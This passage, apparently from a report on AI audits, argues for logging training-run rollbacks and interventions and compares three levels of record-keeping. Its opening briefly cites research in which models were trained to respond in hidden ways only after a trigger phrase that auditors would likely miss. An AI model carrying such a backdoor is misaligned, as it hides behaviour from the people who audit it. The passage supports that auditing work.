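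This argument is right about priorities, and a log can't replace tests. But tests cover only a sample of possible situations. Researchers have trained models to give certain responses only after a particular phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase would probably never find those responses. Researchers have also trained models that scored alike on refusal tests but lost different amounts of refusal behavior in later training.

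These examples show that tests can miss problems, but not that a log of rollbacks would reveal them. The log wouldn't record a planted document unless someone discovered it. Auditors could use the log to decide what to test further. If it shows that engineers skipped part of a small safety dataset late in training, an auditor would know which abilities to test again. If it shows that a faulty GPU affected the start of fine-tuning, the auditor could ask for that stage to be rerun on working machines. If a safety test used a checkpoint from an erased branch, the log would be the only simple way to find out.

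### How much to record

The choice of log depends on which of these uses matters most.

| | Full log | Interventions only | Summary for auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Measurements for every step, all restarts, data order, hashes | Deliberate changes, with reasons and checkpoint hashes | Counts, definitions and the most serious events |
| Size, without checkpoints | Hundreds of megabytes or more | About a megabyte | A few pages |
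| Can match a model to its history | Yes | Yes, if the log also links routine restarts | No |
| Supports repeated segments | Yes, with saved checkpoints, code and data | Only with additional records | No |
| Main weakness | Important events are hard to find, and it exposes the most secrets | Leaves out faults and accidental errors | Depends on the developer's selection |

If the full log holds 100 four-byte measurements per step, it will take up 180 MB over 450,000 steps. Detailed data from thousands of machines could make it far larger.

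A log of interventions is the best starting point, but it also needs a short automatic line for every restart, so that the chain of checkpoints has no gaps. It should also have an entry for every known error that affected the accepted trajectory, including errors that didn't interrupt training. Without these entries, a log that defined intervention strictly would omit a confirmed GPU fault and the thousands of steps during which Marin's engineers had accidentally switched off a limit on updates.

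Auditors could begin with a summary if it defines its terms, including what counts as a spike and how a rollback differs from a restart. The developer would keep the intervention log that the summary is based on for the EU's ten-year documentation period, and the much larger step-by-step records at least until the audit ends. Engineers would have to start the log when the run starts, because many of the checkpoints it refers to may no longer exist by the time the model is ready for an audit.
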